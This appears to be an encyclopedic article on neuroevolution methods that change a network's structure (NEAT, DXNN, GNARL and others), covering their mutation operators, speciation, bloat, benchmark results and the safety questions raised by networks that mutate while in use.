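# Neural networks that change their own structure: structural mutation in evolving agents and its safety questions

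## What it means for a network to change its structure

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many small connected units called neurons. Neuroevolution produces such networks through a computer version of natural selection, in which a program copies networks, alters the copies at random and keeps the ones that perform best. Many of these methods alter only the strengths of the connections. Others also alter the structure, so a descendant can have neurons, connections, sensors or motors that its ancestor lacked. Most structural changes happen between one agent's run and the next. In a smaller body of work, the network changes while it is controlling an agent, and in some of these designs its own activity triggers the change.

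### Neurons, weights and topology

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, called its activation function, to produce one number. Each weight belongs to one connection and sets how strongly the signal on that connection counts and whether it raises or lowers the sum.

A simple example is a small wheeled robot that looks for food. It has two smell sensors, left and right, and a motor on each wheel. Its network has two neurons, one per motor, and both sensors feed both neurons. If the food is ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 0.8 and the right one 0.2. The right wheel's neuron has a weight of 1.0 on the left sensor and 0.5 on the right, so its weighted sum is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The left wheel's neuron has the same weights reversed, so its sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. With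 tanh as the activation function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the outputs are about 0.72 and 0.54. The right wheel turns faster, so the robot swings left towards the food. The sensors then take new readings and the calculation repeats.

*DXNN Platform* (Sher, 2010) calls this loop the sense-think-act cycle. Sensors are the programs or devices that feed data into the network, and actuators are the ones that carry out its outputs. An actuator may drive a wheel or write a value to a database.

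A network's topology is its set of neurons and the connections between them. The robot's topology is two neurons and four connections from the sensors, and its weights are four numbers. Learning in the usual sense changes only the weights, while structural change adds or removes neurons or connections.

The difference matters because topology limits what any choice of weights can achieve. If the robot rolls behind a box and the smell vanishes, both sums fall to zero and the wheels stop. No setting of the four weights can prevent this, because the network keeps no record of earlier sensor readings. If the network gains a neuron whose output feeds back into itself, that loop can keep a signal going after its source has disappeared. With suitable weights, the robot can then go on turning towards the place where it last smelled food. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026), a proposal for networks that grow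 while in service, makes the general point that learning moves a model within the set of functions its topology allows but cannot change that set. Setting a weight to zero has the same effect as deleting the connection, so learning can imitate the removal of a connection but not the addition of one.

Evolution works on a stored description of the network (the genotype), from which a program builds the working network (the phenotype). An experimenter might build a hundred foraging robots, each from a different genotype, let each run for a few minutes and count the food it collects as its fitness. The program then discards the poor performers, copies the genotypes of the good ones and applies random changes (mutations) to the copies. Sher's DXNN, a software platform for evolving networks, removes the lower half of the population, clones survivors according to their fitness and size, and mutates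 each clone before it runs. Average fitness tends to rise over many generations, although many mutants do worse than their parents.

Evolving a network doesn't require anyone to know its correct outputs, such as the right wheel speeds. *Neuroevolution*, an MIT Press textbook by Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), recommends the approach for problems with sparse rewards and goals that are hard to define. Its chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* explains that an evolutionary algorithm needs only the total score at the end of a run, so it suits tasks where only the outcome can be measured.

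### Who makes the change, and when

The extra neuron with its loop could get into the foraging robot's network in three quite different ways.

The most common kind of structural change is *offspring mutation*. After the robot finishes its run, a program copies its genotype and adds the neuron to the copy at random. The original robot never changes. The copy's fitness later determines whether it leaves descendants. The copy is only a database entry until it runs, so a person could take as long as they need to inspect the new network first. DXNN also keeps a history list in each genotype that records every mutation in the order the program applied it. When a run produces thousands of copies, though, people may not inspect them.

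In *live mutation*, an outside process, such as a supervising program on a timer or an engineer with a laptop, decides to add the neuron and inserts it into the network while that network is driving the robot across the floor. The process can wait for a person to approve the change, but the robot keeps moving in the meantime, so the neuron may take effect in circumstances the reviewer didn't have in mind. The altered network's actual behavior can be checked only while it is controlling the robot.

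In *self-triggered mutation*, the network's own activity determines when, and perhaps where, its structure changes, with no outside decision. For example, one of the robot's actuators might act on the network instead of on a wheel, adding a neuron whenever the signal to it passes some threshold. Sher mentioned this possibility in 2010, in a list of things an actuator program might do. The designers choose the mechanism beforehand, so people can study the rule in advance, but they can inspect each particular change only afterwards, from a log, unless the designers have built in a pause.

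The last two cases can be hard to tell apart. For example, a supervising program might add neurons from outside whenever the robot's internal activity crosses a threshold. It makes sense to class such a system as self-triggered because the robot's activity causes the change, and the classification depends on the cause rather than on which software carries the change out.

A safety result about one case does not automatically hold for another. An experimenter who shows that bad mutants die out over fifty generations has shown something about a population, and rather little about one robot that acquires a bad mutation in a room full of people. Three safety questions apply in every case:

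- Can anyone predict how the robot will behave once the new neuron is in place?
- Does the robot stay under its operators' control, still pursuing the goal they set and still stopping when they tell it to?
- Can people see what changed, and work out what the change does?

### From fixed layouts to networks that grow

Early experimenters mostly chose a topology by hand and used evolution only to search for the weights. The usual choice, as Stanley and Miikkulainen recount in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), was one hidden layer (a row of neurons between inputs and outputs) with every possible connection in place. Such a network can in principle approximate any continuous function, which was a reasonable argument for not searching for other layouts. GNARL, which Peter Angeline and colleagues published in 1994, nevertheless evolved topology and weights together.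 It did not use crossover, the mixing of two parents' genotypes, because a mixture of two differently shaped networks often works worse than either. EPNet, by Xin Yao and Yong Liu (1997), also avoided crossover. According to Sher's summary, it added and removed neurons by mutation and tuned the weights with a form of backpropagation, the standard gradient method for training networks.

None of this settled whether evolving a network's topology was worthwhile. In 1996 Frédéric Gruau and colleagues evolved both the topology and the weights of a network that solved the hardest version yet of pole balancing, a test in which a controller moves a cart to keep poles upright on it. Three years later a method that kept the topology fixed solved the same problem five times faster. Risto Miikkulainen, whose group had produced the faster method, recalls in *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, another chapter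 of the textbook, that around 1999 he told his doctoral student Kenneth Stanley he did not think evolving the topology would work. Stanley carried on and developed NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), published in 2002. It starts from networks with no hidden neurons and lets mutation add structure over the generations. On pole balancing it was 25 times faster than Gruau's method and five times faster than the fixed-topology method. These comparisons cover a single family of benchmarks, but more than two hundred later methods build on NEAT, according to *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*. DXNN followed in 2010. Sher wrote it in Erlang, a language for programs made of many small processes running side by side, and gave it mutations that connect new sensors and actuators as well as new neurons. In their standard form, GNARL, EPNet, NEAT and DXNN all use offspring mutation.

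Growth within a single lifetime came later. In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (2023), Najarro and colleagues grew a controller from a single neuron, with a small network inside each neuron that controls whether it divides. They described this as growth during the agent's life, in contrast to NEAT, but the growth ended before the agent began its task and did not depend on experience. In the system that Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues describe in *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024), connections appear and disappear while the agent acts, in response to its own activity and reward, which makes the change self-triggered. Related work from 2026 includes Xie's SoftModel and *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, a study of grown networks whose weights keep adjusting during use.

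### Present use and size

The textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Miikkulainen is the easiest way to see the state of the field in 2025. Miikkulainen (2025) called it the first text of its kind in the announcement *neuroevolution book*. Its introductory material includes evolving a topology with NEAT. Much of the second half is about using evolution to design other kinds of AI, by searching for architectures for deep networks, tuning how they learn, and merging language models. When evolution changes topology in that work, it generally does so before the finished network goes into use, so this too is offspring mutation.

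The textbook's examples of evolved agents include controllers for a finless rocket's engines, robot arms, four-legged walkers, simulated racing cars and the soldiers of NERO, a video game in which the player trains a team by adjusting what counts as fitness. Only some of these controllers have evolving topologies. Other examples include decision aids for land use and pandemic policy. Much of this work runs in simulation.

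The networks can be tiny. For a version of pole balancing with two poles and no information about speed, NEAT found a controller with a single hidden neuron. Like the one in the foraging robot, that neuron feeds back into itself, which lets it detect whether the poles are falling towards each other or apart. The networks of Plantec and colleagues have 32 or 64 neurons, and the number stays fixed for life. A network of 64 neurons can have at most 4,096 connections, counting those from each neuron to itself.

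Leading language models are far larger, and their topology stays fixed after training. In August 2026, Xie described the general situation as a double freeze, in which developers settle a model's number of units, connections and depth before training starts and stop changing its weights when training ends. Other sources from 2026 discuss only the weights, but they also suggest a fixed structure, because a new connection would add a new weight. Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, writes that the weights of a conventional language model stay frozen after training, and Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, describes deployed models as largely static. Providers do replace their models with updated versions, but they do so centrally, every few weeks or months rather than after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive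 Models with Attention* (2026). Many large models also use a mixture of experts design, which uses only a fraction of the stored weights for any given piece of text. The model chooses a route through an unchanged graph, although this can look like a network rewiring itself.

Research systems have begun to change weights that are usually frozen. Hernández-Lobato proposes a model that generates some of its weights from the conversation in progress. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers. The model edited the weights, and its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Both projects change the weights but not the network's graph.

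Most of the direct evidence about structural mutation therefore comes from networks far smaller than a modern language model. A model with 27 billion parameters is more than six million times the size of a network with 4,096 connections. The two kinds of system could still be combined without any language model altering its own topology. Xie designed SoftModel as a tool for a language model, which stays unchanged while it teaches and enlarges a small network that holds expertise on one subject in a few kilobytes of weights.

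## How neurons and connections are added, removed and rewired

NEAT and DXNN change a network's structure through mutation operators. Each operator makes one kind of change to the stored genotype, such as inserting a neuron into a connection. All the results below concern mutations made to offspring, so none of these networks gains or loses a neuron while controlling an agent.

### NEAT's two structural operators

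NEAT stores a network as a list of node genes and a list of connection genes. The node genes list the network's inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. Each connection gene records the connection's source node, target node and weight, whether it is on or off, and an innovation number, a serial number that identifies the gene for the rest of the experiment. The foraging robot's genotype would have four node genes, for two sensors and two wheel neurons, and four connection genes, numbered 1 to 4.

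The add-connection operator picks two nodes with no connection between them and appends one connection gene with a random weight. The add-node operator splits an existing connection by switching it off, creating a neuron in its place and appending two connection genes. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old connection's weight.

Two such mutations could give the robot the memory it lacked behind the box. First, the program splits the connection from the left sensor to the right wheel, which creates a neuron and genes 5 and 6. Some generations later, it connects that neuron to itself, which creates gene 7. The loop's weight starts at a random value that will probably be wrong, so weight mutation then has to find one that holds the smell signal for a useful length of time.

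Structural mutations are much rarer than weight mutations. In a population of 150, Stanley and Miikkulainen gave each offspring a 3% chance of gaining a neuron, a 5% chance of gaining a connection, and an 80% chance of having its weights changed. They chose these settings by experiment, and found that evolution needs new connections significantly more often than new neurons.

### One insertion in numbers

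The rule for the two new weights is there to keep the first effect of an insertion small. Suppose a sensor sends 0.5 along a connection with a weight of 2 to a wheel neuron, which uses tanh and has no other input. The wheel neuron's output before and after an insertion is:

- **Before:** tanh(2 × 0.5) = 0.762
- **After, by NEAT's rule (weights 1 and 2):** tanh(2 × tanh(1 × 0.5)) = tanh(2 × 0.462) = 0.728
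- **After, with weights −1.2 and 0.7:** tanh(0.7 × tanh(−1.2 × 0.5)) = tanh(0.7 × −0.537) = −0.359

The wheel slows by about 4% under NEAT's rule but runs backwards with the other pair of weights, even though the new topology is the same in both cases.

Even under NEAT's rule, the size of the disturbance depends on the signal and the activation function. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so for a sensor reading of 0.1 the output changes by less than half a percent. *Evolving neural networks to follow trajectories of arbitrary complexity* (Inden and Jost, 2019) combined the rule with tanh neurons, as in the example. Stanley and Miikkulainen used a steep sigmoid, whose output runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. With this function and the same weight of 2, a sensor reading of zero produces an output of 0.5 before the insertion. Afterwards, the new neuron passes on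 0.5 instead of zero, and the output rises to 0.993.

Adding a neuron can also change a network's timing. In Inden and Jost's networks, each neuron reads the others' outputs from the previous time step, so an inserted neuron delays the signal by one step. Other operators leave the output unchanged at the moment of insertion, but NEAT's changes it, and Stanley and Miikkulainen expected most structural mutations to lower fitness at first. Much of the rest of their method deals with this initial loss.

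### Innovation numbers, crossover and species

NEAT can build an offspring from two parents, but combining two networks can lose neurons that both parents have. Suppose two parents have the same three hidden neurons, stored in the order A, B, C in one and C, B, A in the other. They compute the same function, but an offspring that inherits its first neuron from the second parent and the rest from the first gets C, B, C and loses A. A network with n hidden neurons has n! equivalent orderings, which is more than three million for ten neurons. Matching neurons is even harder when the parents have different topologies.

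Innovation numbers identify matching genes in different networks by recording where each gene came from. A global counter gives every new connection gene the next number, and offspring inherit the number unchanged. Two genes with the same number therefore represent the same connection, although their weights may differ. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, the program gives both copies the same number.

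For crossover, the program lines up the parents' genes by number. Where both parents have a gene, the offspring takes one version at random. It also inherits the genes that only the fitter parent has, or, if the parents are equally fit, takes unmatched genes from either at random. If a connection is off in either parent, it has a 75% chance of being off in the offspring. A connection that was replaced by an inserted neuron may therefore switch back on generations later, and the signal then travels both directly and through the neuron.

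The same numbers supply a measure of how different two networks are:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

D is the number of disjoint genes, which are unmatched genes within the range of the other parent's innovation numbers, and E is the number of excess genes, which lie beyond that range. W̄ is the average difference in weight between matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genotype, although the experimenter can set it to 1 when both genotypes have fewer than 20 genes. Stanley and Miikkulainen mostly used c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4. With these values and N = 1, if the original robot has genes 1 to 4, its descendant has genes 1 to 7, and the weights of their matching genes differ by 0.5 on average, then δ = 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2.

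NEAT uses this distance to divide the population into species. It compares each new network with one representative of each existing species and puts it in the first species where δ is below a threshold, usually 3.0. The network of the robot with the memory loop is at a distance of 3.2 from its ancestor, which is above the threshold, so NEAT creates a new species for it unless it is close enough to the representative of another species.

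The program then shares fitness within each species by dividing each network's score by the number of members. A species receives offspring in proportion to the sum of these adjusted scores, which equals its average fitness. If one species has 40 ordinary robots that collect 20 pieces of food each, and another has 4 robots with badly tuned loops that collect 8 each, the robots with loops receive 8/28, or about 29%, of the next generation, even though they make up only an eleventh of the population. That gives evolution time to tune the loop. If a species' best score doesn't improve for 15 generations, its members stop reproducing.

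NEAT is designed to keep some mutants that perform worse than their ancestors. This does little harm in a simulator, but it would be questionable for robots working near people.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested what each part of NEAT contributes by removing parts and running the rest on pole balancing. When they replaced growth with a fixed layer of ten hidden neurons, 80% of runs failed. Without crossover every run succeeded, but a solution took an average of 5,557 network trials, against 3,600 for full NEAT. The effect of speciation is harder to isolate, because new structure can't survive without it in a population that starts with no hidden neurons. They therefore started the version without species from random topologies, and five of its 20 runs failed (25%). The fair comparison is with a version that kept species but also started from random topologies, in which one run failed (5%).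 Successful runs took about equally long in both versions.

### DXNN's cycle

Sher argued that protecting unfit networks in this way encourages useless growth. DXNN has no species. Its four-step cycle tunes the weights of each new topology before selection, so that a good structure isn't discarded merely because its initial weights were poor.

The program tunes the network's weights by hill climbing. It runs the network on its task, scores it, saves its weights, changes some of them at random and runs it again. If the score improves, it keeps the new weights, and otherwise it restores the old ones. It stops when the number of failures in a row reaches a limit. The limit is a base number that the experimenter picks plus the square root of the number of weights being tuned. With a base of 20 and 16 weights, the limit is 24.

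Tuning concentrates on the neurons that structural mutation affected most recently, along with a few older ones. Sher chose this approach because a large network has too many weights to search them all again after each small addition. During tuning, the topology stays the same and the weights change between attempts at the task.

After removing the less fit half, the program gives each survivor places in the next generation in proportion to its fitness divided by its number of neurons. A robot with four neurons must therefore collect twice as much food as a robot with two to get as many places, while a robot with 101 neurons needs only 1% more than a robot with 100.

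**Cloning.** A survivor with more than one place keeps one for itself and fills the others with copies. There is no crossover.

**Mutation.** Each copy receives a random number of mutations between 1 and √N, where N is the parent's number of neurons. The program draws each mutation at random from a list of operators:

- **Add neuron:** create a neuron and link it to and from randomly chosen parts of the network.
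- **Add link:** create a connection, which may run backwards and form a loop.
- **Splice neuron:** disconnect two connected neurons and reconnect them through a new one.
- **Change activation function:** replace a neuron's tanh, for example, with a sine.
- **Change learning method:** replace the rule by which a neuron adjusts its own weights during a run. One option is no adjustment at all.
- **Add bias:** give a neuron a constant input, so that it can produce an output even when all its other inputs are zero.

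Two further operators connect sensors and actuators. Some of these mutations change a network's behavior considerably without directly altering its connections. For instance, if a mutation switches on learning in a wheel neuron, the robot ends with different weights from those it started with.

In a second version of the platform, which Sher (2010) described in *Discover & eXplore Neural Network (DXNN) Platform, a Modular TWEANN*, neurons belong to clusters, each with its own supervising program. (TWEANN stands for topology and weight evolving artificial neural network, the general name for these methods.) Once there are enough neurons per cluster, a single mutation can also add an entire cluster.

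Under the √N rule, the robot with two neurons produces offspring with one mutation each, while a network of 100 neurons produces offspring with up to ten. Sher argued that one extra neuron transforms a network of one but hardly affects a network of a million. That may be true on average, but the effect of a mutation also depends on where it occurs, so the number of mutations is only a rough guide to how differently an offspring will behave. In one NEAT run that Stanley and Miikkulainen traced, a species had already evolved a way to compare the short pole's speed with the long pole's angle. In the 28th generation, a single new connection brought in the cart's position, and the species solved the task after one more generation of weight changes.

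### Taking structure away

Neither of Sher's two operator lists includes a way to remove a neuron or a connection. Basic NEAT also lacks one, so it can only produce networks of similar or greater complexity, as Hadjiivanov and Blair (2020) point out in *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution*. A later extension of NEAT added a pruning phase, which starts when the population's average complexity passes a preset threshold.

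GNARL had removal from the beginning. Saunders, Angeline and Pollack, in *Structural and Behavioral Evolution of Recurrent Networks*, a short paper from 1993, describe four structural operators that add neurons, delete neurons, add links and delete links. A quantity that they call temperature controls how severe the changes are:

T = 1 − f/f_max

Here f is the parent's fitness and f_max is the highest possible fitness. If a robot can collect at most 50 pieces of food, a parent that collects 10 has a temperature of 0.8, and its offspring differ from it a lot. A parent that collects 45 has a temperature of 0.1, and its offspring stay close to it. The formula only works if the highest possible fitness is known, which is easy for a fixed supply of food and much harder for an open-ended task.

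GNARL adds new neurons without connections and new links with a weight of zero, so neither affects the output at first. But when it deletes a neuron, it also deletes all of that neuron's links, and whatever the neuron contributed disappears at once. If GNARL deleted the foraging robot's looped neuron, the offspring would lack memory from the start.

Saunders and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ant that follows a broken trail of food. Two runs of 2,090 and 1,595 generations produced ants that collected 81 and 82 of the 89 pieces within 200 steps. Their networks worked differently. When they met no food, the first ant repeated a fixed cycle of four right turns and a step forward, while the second alternated between turning and moving without ever settling into an exact cycle.

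EPNet also favors small networks by trying deletions before additions. A network grows only when deletions have failed to produce a good enough offspring.

Deleting a neuron is less disruptive if its inputs are first connected directly to its outputs. Cortex, Hadjiivanov and Blair's system, links each input to each output except where this would create a loop. The signals still have a path, but the calculation the neuron performed on them is lost. The method can increase the number of connections, since deleting a neuron with three inputs and two outputs removes five connections and may add up to six.

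### Bloat and the rate of mutation

Bloat is growth in a network's size without a matching gain in fitness. It happens easily when operators add more than they remove and extra neurons carry no fitness penalty. NEAT shows a mild form of it on XOR, a small test problem in which a network must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One hidden neuron is enough to solve XOR, but Stanley and Miikkulainen's solutions had 2.35 hidden neurons on average over 100 runs, and only 22 runs found the smallest network.

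Bloat can also stop evolution from making progress, because every useless neuron adds weights that mutation has to search. Sher cites a robot arm experiment in which NEAT kept failing as its networks grew. EANT2, which like DXNN optimizes a network's weights and changes its structure in separate steps, succeeded on the same task.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Stanley and Miikkulainen objected to penalizing networks for their size, because nobody knows in advance how large the penalty should be and any penalty changes the designer's goal. They preferred to start with no hidden neurons and keep only the additions that survived selection. Sher's size penalty avoids part of the problem because it is relative, but it still rests on the assumption that a network with twice as many neurons should perform twice as well.

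One of Inden and Jost's operators creates a neuron that feeds an output but has no inputs. The neuron does nothing at first, and some of these neurons never become useful. Inden and Jost considered this bloat acceptable because the operator gave evolution places to start new modules and greatly increased fitness.

They also explained why growth tends to stall however it starts. If every gene has a fixed chance of mutating, a larger genotype gets more mutations per generation, and eventually harmful ones accumulate faster than selection can remove them. If every genotype instead gets a fixed number of mutations, any particular gene takes longer to change as the genotype grows. Sher's √N rule is a compromise between the two, since the maximum number of mutations rises with size while the rate per neuron falls.

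Inden and Jost froze older structure and allowed mutations only in the newest parts. They tested this on simulated agents that had to follow a long, winding path without sensors. With freezing and three other changes to the standard method, including the operator for new modules, the complexity of the agents' behavior grew roughly linearly over thousands of generations. It reached up to a hundred times what standard methods achieved, although freezing was not the biggest contributor.

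The rate of mutation can also evolve. In *Evolution of Plastic Learning in Spiking Networks via Memristive Connections*, Howard, Gale and colleagues (2012) evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to drive round a box to reach a light. Each network carried its own probabilities for adding or removing a neuron, for choosing addition over removal, and for switching a connection on or off. When a network produced an offspring, the program multiplied each inherited rate by e^z, with z drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most of these factors were moderate, but about one in six was greater than 2.7, and rates were capped at 1.

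After 1,000 generations, the average chance of adding or removing a neuron was between about 2% and 7%, depending on the type of connection in the network. Nearly nine in ten of these changes were removals. The experimenters set only the range from which each network drew its random starting value. Anyone who approved such a system because its structure changes slowly would have no guarantee that its descendants would change as slowly.

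### Pole balancing, 2002 to 2010

The main evidence that evolving structure helps comes from double pole balancing. A cart on a 4.8-meter track carries two hinged poles, one 1 meter long and the other 0.1 meters. The network pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds and has to keep both poles up for 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, the network receives the positions and speeds of the cart and poles, while in the harder version it receives only the positions and needs some form of memory to work out the speeds. Researchers compare methods by the average number of evaluations, meaning scored trials of a network, before one succeeds.

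On the easier version, Stanley and Miikkulainen's NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations and ESP, the fixed-topology method from Miikkulainen's group, needed 3,800, which is not a significant difference. NEAT's networks were smaller, with at most four hidden neurons compared with ten in the fixed-topology networks. On the harder version, NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations and ESP needed 169,466. NEAT became known for this fivefold advantage, almost all of which arose because ESP got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution, while NEAT never did.

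The solutions in these experiments were also limited. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested the winning networks from 625 different starting positions, for about 20 seconds each. NEAT's winners kept the poles up from 286 of them on average, fewer than half, and the other methods did about as well.

Sher ran DXNN on the same task in 2010, with populations of only ten networks and 100 runs per version. Sher tested the harder version with and without a fitness function that penalizes rapid shaking of the cart. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues had devised this function because a network can keep the poles up by shaking the cart, without estimating the missing speeds. The table gives the average number of evaluations from Sher's comparison.

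| Method | Evolves topology | With speeds | Without speeds | Without speeds, shaking penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXNN | Yes | 725 | 2,359 | 2,313 |
| NEAT | Yes | 3,600 | not given | 6,929 |
| CoSyNE | No | 954 | 1,249 | 3,416 |
| CMA-ES | No | 895 | 3,521 | 6,061 |
| ESP | No | 3,800 | 7,374 | 26,342 |

DXNN came first in two of the three columns, with networks of no more than three neurons. This result is weaker than it looks, because Sher took the other methods' figures from an earlier publication instead of rerunning them. Small differences in set-up can change these figures considerably. For example, NEAT's 6,929 is about a fifth of what Stanley and Miikkulainen had reported for the penalized task. The table also shows that evolving the topology was not necessary for speed. CoSyNE and CMA-ES, which search only for weights, beat NEAT in every column that has a NEAT figure, although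 a person had to choose their topology first.

Sher's parameter tests give more evidence on how structure and weights interact. All of them used the harder task with the penalty, and a run counted as a failure if it found no solution after 50,000 evaluations or 100 generations. One set varied the tuning effort by changing the base number of consecutive failures that ends tuning. Another set held that number at 50 and varied how far a single mutation could move a weight.

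| Setting | Runs that failed | Average evaluations | Average neurons in a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning stops after 1 failure | 46% | 1,596 | 8.5 |
| 5 failures | 10% | 1,545 | 4.7 |
| 10 failures | none reported | 2,084 | 3.59 |
| 20 failures | none reported | 2,313 | 2.74 |
| 100 failures | none reported | 3,919 | 2.44 |
| Weights move by up to π | none reported | 2,951 | 2.62 |
| Up to 0.5 | none reported | 5,135 | 2.92 |
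| Up to 0.3 | 22% | 14,594 | 5.94 |
| Up to 0.2 | 56% | 25,038 | 11.76 |
| Up to 0.1 | 100% | no solution | no solution |

In both sets, the networks grew larger when the search for weights was worse. Two or three neurons were enough with a good search, but successful networks needed up to four times as many with a poor one, and many runs never succeeded. The program probably stopped searching for weights before finding ones that suited a sound topology, and added more neurons instead. This evidence suggests that bloat comes partly from poor tuning, which an operator for removing neurons would not fix.

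These older experiments can't show how structural evolution compares with today's gradient training. Sher's full comparison includes only one gradient-trained method, an early form of reinforcement learning called Q-MLP, which needed 10,582 evaluations on the easier version. Since then, researchers have often combined the two approaches, using evolution to design a deep network's architecture and supervised training to set its weights. Inden and Jost noted in 2019 that the resulting architectures were often better than those designed by hand.

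### The records these methods keep

NEAT and DXNN both record structural changes, mainly because their algorithms need the information. NEAT's innovation numbers show which connections two networks inherited from the same mutation, and the order in which new connections first appeared. But NEAT checks for duplicates only within a generation, so if the same connection arises independently in generations 10 and 40, it gets two numbers and looks like two separate innovations.

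DXNN keeps a fuller record in each network's History list, where every entry gives the operator, the identifier of the part it acted on and any extra details. For the foraging robot, the list might show a splice that created a neuron, followed by a new link from that neuron to itself. Each network also has a Generation counter, which goes up by one whenever the network passes through structural mutation. Each neuron has its own counter, which the program sets to the network's current value when a mutation affects that neuron. In a network at generation 12, a neuron marked 5 has gone seven rounds without a structural change. The tuning step uses these numbers to find the newest neurons.

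Some methods don't let researchers follow a single neuron over time. When Cortex deletes a neuron, it lowers every higher identifier by one to close the gap, so neuron 7 in a parent may be neuron 6 in its offspring.

DXNN's History list also records only the structural operators. During tuning, each successful set of weights overwrites the previous one. If the entries were detailed enough, replaying the list from the first ancestor could rebuild the network's topology, but not its weights. In the worked insertion, the weights alone determined whether the wheel slowed slightly or ran backwards.

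## How an agent gains new sensors and actuators

Two of DXNN's mutation operators, "Add Sensor Tag" and "Add Actuator Tag", give an offspring a new source of data or a new way to act. Mutations that add only neurons and connections leave it with the same sensors and actuators as its parent. Like Sher's other operators, these two alter a copy of the genotype before that copy runs.

### Choosing a device from a list

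A tag is the name of a sensor or actuator program. The researcher writes these programs and lists those a population may use. Sher usually starts a population with one sensor and one actuator and lets evolution add others from the list.

"Add Sensor Tag" connects an unused sensor from the list to a random neuron. "Add Actuator Tag" does the same with an unused actuator. The researcher sets the probability of each operator separately, and can make new sensors common and new actuators rare, or rule out new actuators by setting their probability to zero.

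Suppose the foraging robot's list also contains a light sensor and a gripper. One offspring gains a connection from the light sensor to the right wheel's neuron, with a weight of −1. When food is ahead and to the left, the smell readings still give that neuron a sum of 0.9, but in a bright room a light reading of 0.9 cancels it. The right wheel stops, and the robot turns away from the food. DXNN's tuning step would try other weights before selection. In another offspring, the same neuron also drives the gripper, so at first the gripper closes whenever the right wheel speeds up.

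Many sensors output several values at once, such as the pixels of a camera image. DXNN therefore has three types of sensor link, which carry a single value, all the values from one sensor, or all the values from every sensor. Sher gives the example of a neuron that needs only the 53rd of a sensor's 100 values. A single-value link has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the right value, whereas a neuron that receives all 100 would have to evolve 99 weights of zero. If the neuron needs all 100 values, one mutation can add a link that carries them all, while single-value links would take 100 mutations. In the modular version of DXNN, Sher connects each sensor to a cluster of neurons instead of to single neurons.

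### Useful and useless inputs

Machine learning researchers call the choice of inputs feature selection. A person usually makes this choice and has to guess which measurements matter. The sensor operator lets evolution make part of it, because offspring with a helpful new sensor score higher and leave more descendants. A sensor can be a physical device or a column in a table of data. In the second case, DXNN searches for the columns worth reading.

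Selection is probably less effective at removing useless inputs. DXNN's size penalty counts neurons, so a new sensor link doesn't increase it. DXNN also can't remove links, so a network could keep a sensor that hardly affects its output, and a later weight change could then increase that sensor's effect.

*Automatic Feature Selection via Neuroevolution* (Whiteson, Stone and colleagues, 2005) introduced FS-NEAT, which adds feature selection to NEAT. NEAT's first networks usually connect every input to every output. FS-NEAT's start with one random connection from an input to an output, according to the experiment notes *Different initial NNs*, and must gain any others by mutation. In a simulated car race, FS-NEAT learned better and faster than regular NEAT, and its networks were smaller and used fewer inputs. It still performed well when Whiteson and colleagues made the choice of inputs harder.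 *Automated Feature Selection in Neuroevolution* (Tan, Hartley and colleagues) describes a later variant called "feature deselective" NEAT, which, as its name suggests, discards inputs.

FS-NEAT and DXNN both choose from inputs that a person has supplied. DXNN also chooses actuators this way, and its list of options can grow between generations if the researcher writes a new device program.

### The Flatland experiments

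Sher tested the sensor operator in Flatland, a simulated two-dimensional world without walls. The robots are circles with two driven wheels, modeled on the Khepera, a small research robot. They can have a range sensor, a color sensor or both. Each sensor covers a 90-degree arc in front of the robot with five rays. The range sensor returns distances to objects, and the color sensor returns their colors as numbers.

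A robot starts with 1,000 energy points and uses them up by moving and turning. It loses 0.1 points per step even when sitting still. The robot dies when its energy runs out, when a predator eats it, or after 20,000 steps. Its fitness is the number of plants it has eaten (or prey, for a predator), plus up to one point for surviving the first 1,000 steps.

The program keeps the best genotypes of dead robots and normally creates each new robot as a mutated copy of one of them. One time in ten, it puts the unmutated parent back into the world instead, which shows whether its old high score still holds after conditions have changed.

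Some populations began with both sensors, while others began with only the range sensor and had to evolve a link to the color sensor. In each of the two food experiments, Sher ran each starting point ten times with a population of 10 and ten times with a population of 20. The sensor and actuator operators each had a 10% chance of selection during structural mutation. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 offspring draws the sensor operator is about 88%, so the link should appear early, though the network must still evolve to use it.

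| Experiment | Evaluations per run | Neurons per network | Populations that began with range sensors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 25,000 | 6–10 | Fitness close to that of populations with both sensors |
| Food and poison | 50,000 | 10–20 | Similar fitness, reached more slowly, with more compact networks |
| Predators and prey | 100,000 | not given | Similar strategies |

A robot eats a plant by running over it, which gives the robot 500 energy points. The plant then disappears and regrows elsewhere. The robots began to adapt after about 5,000 evaluations. At first they swarmed around the nearest plant, which only one of them could eat. After about 10,000 evaluations, robots in every run headed for plants that others were not swarming around. The range-only populations quickly evolved links to the color sensor. All four versions had some runs that produced robots with a fitness of about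 120.

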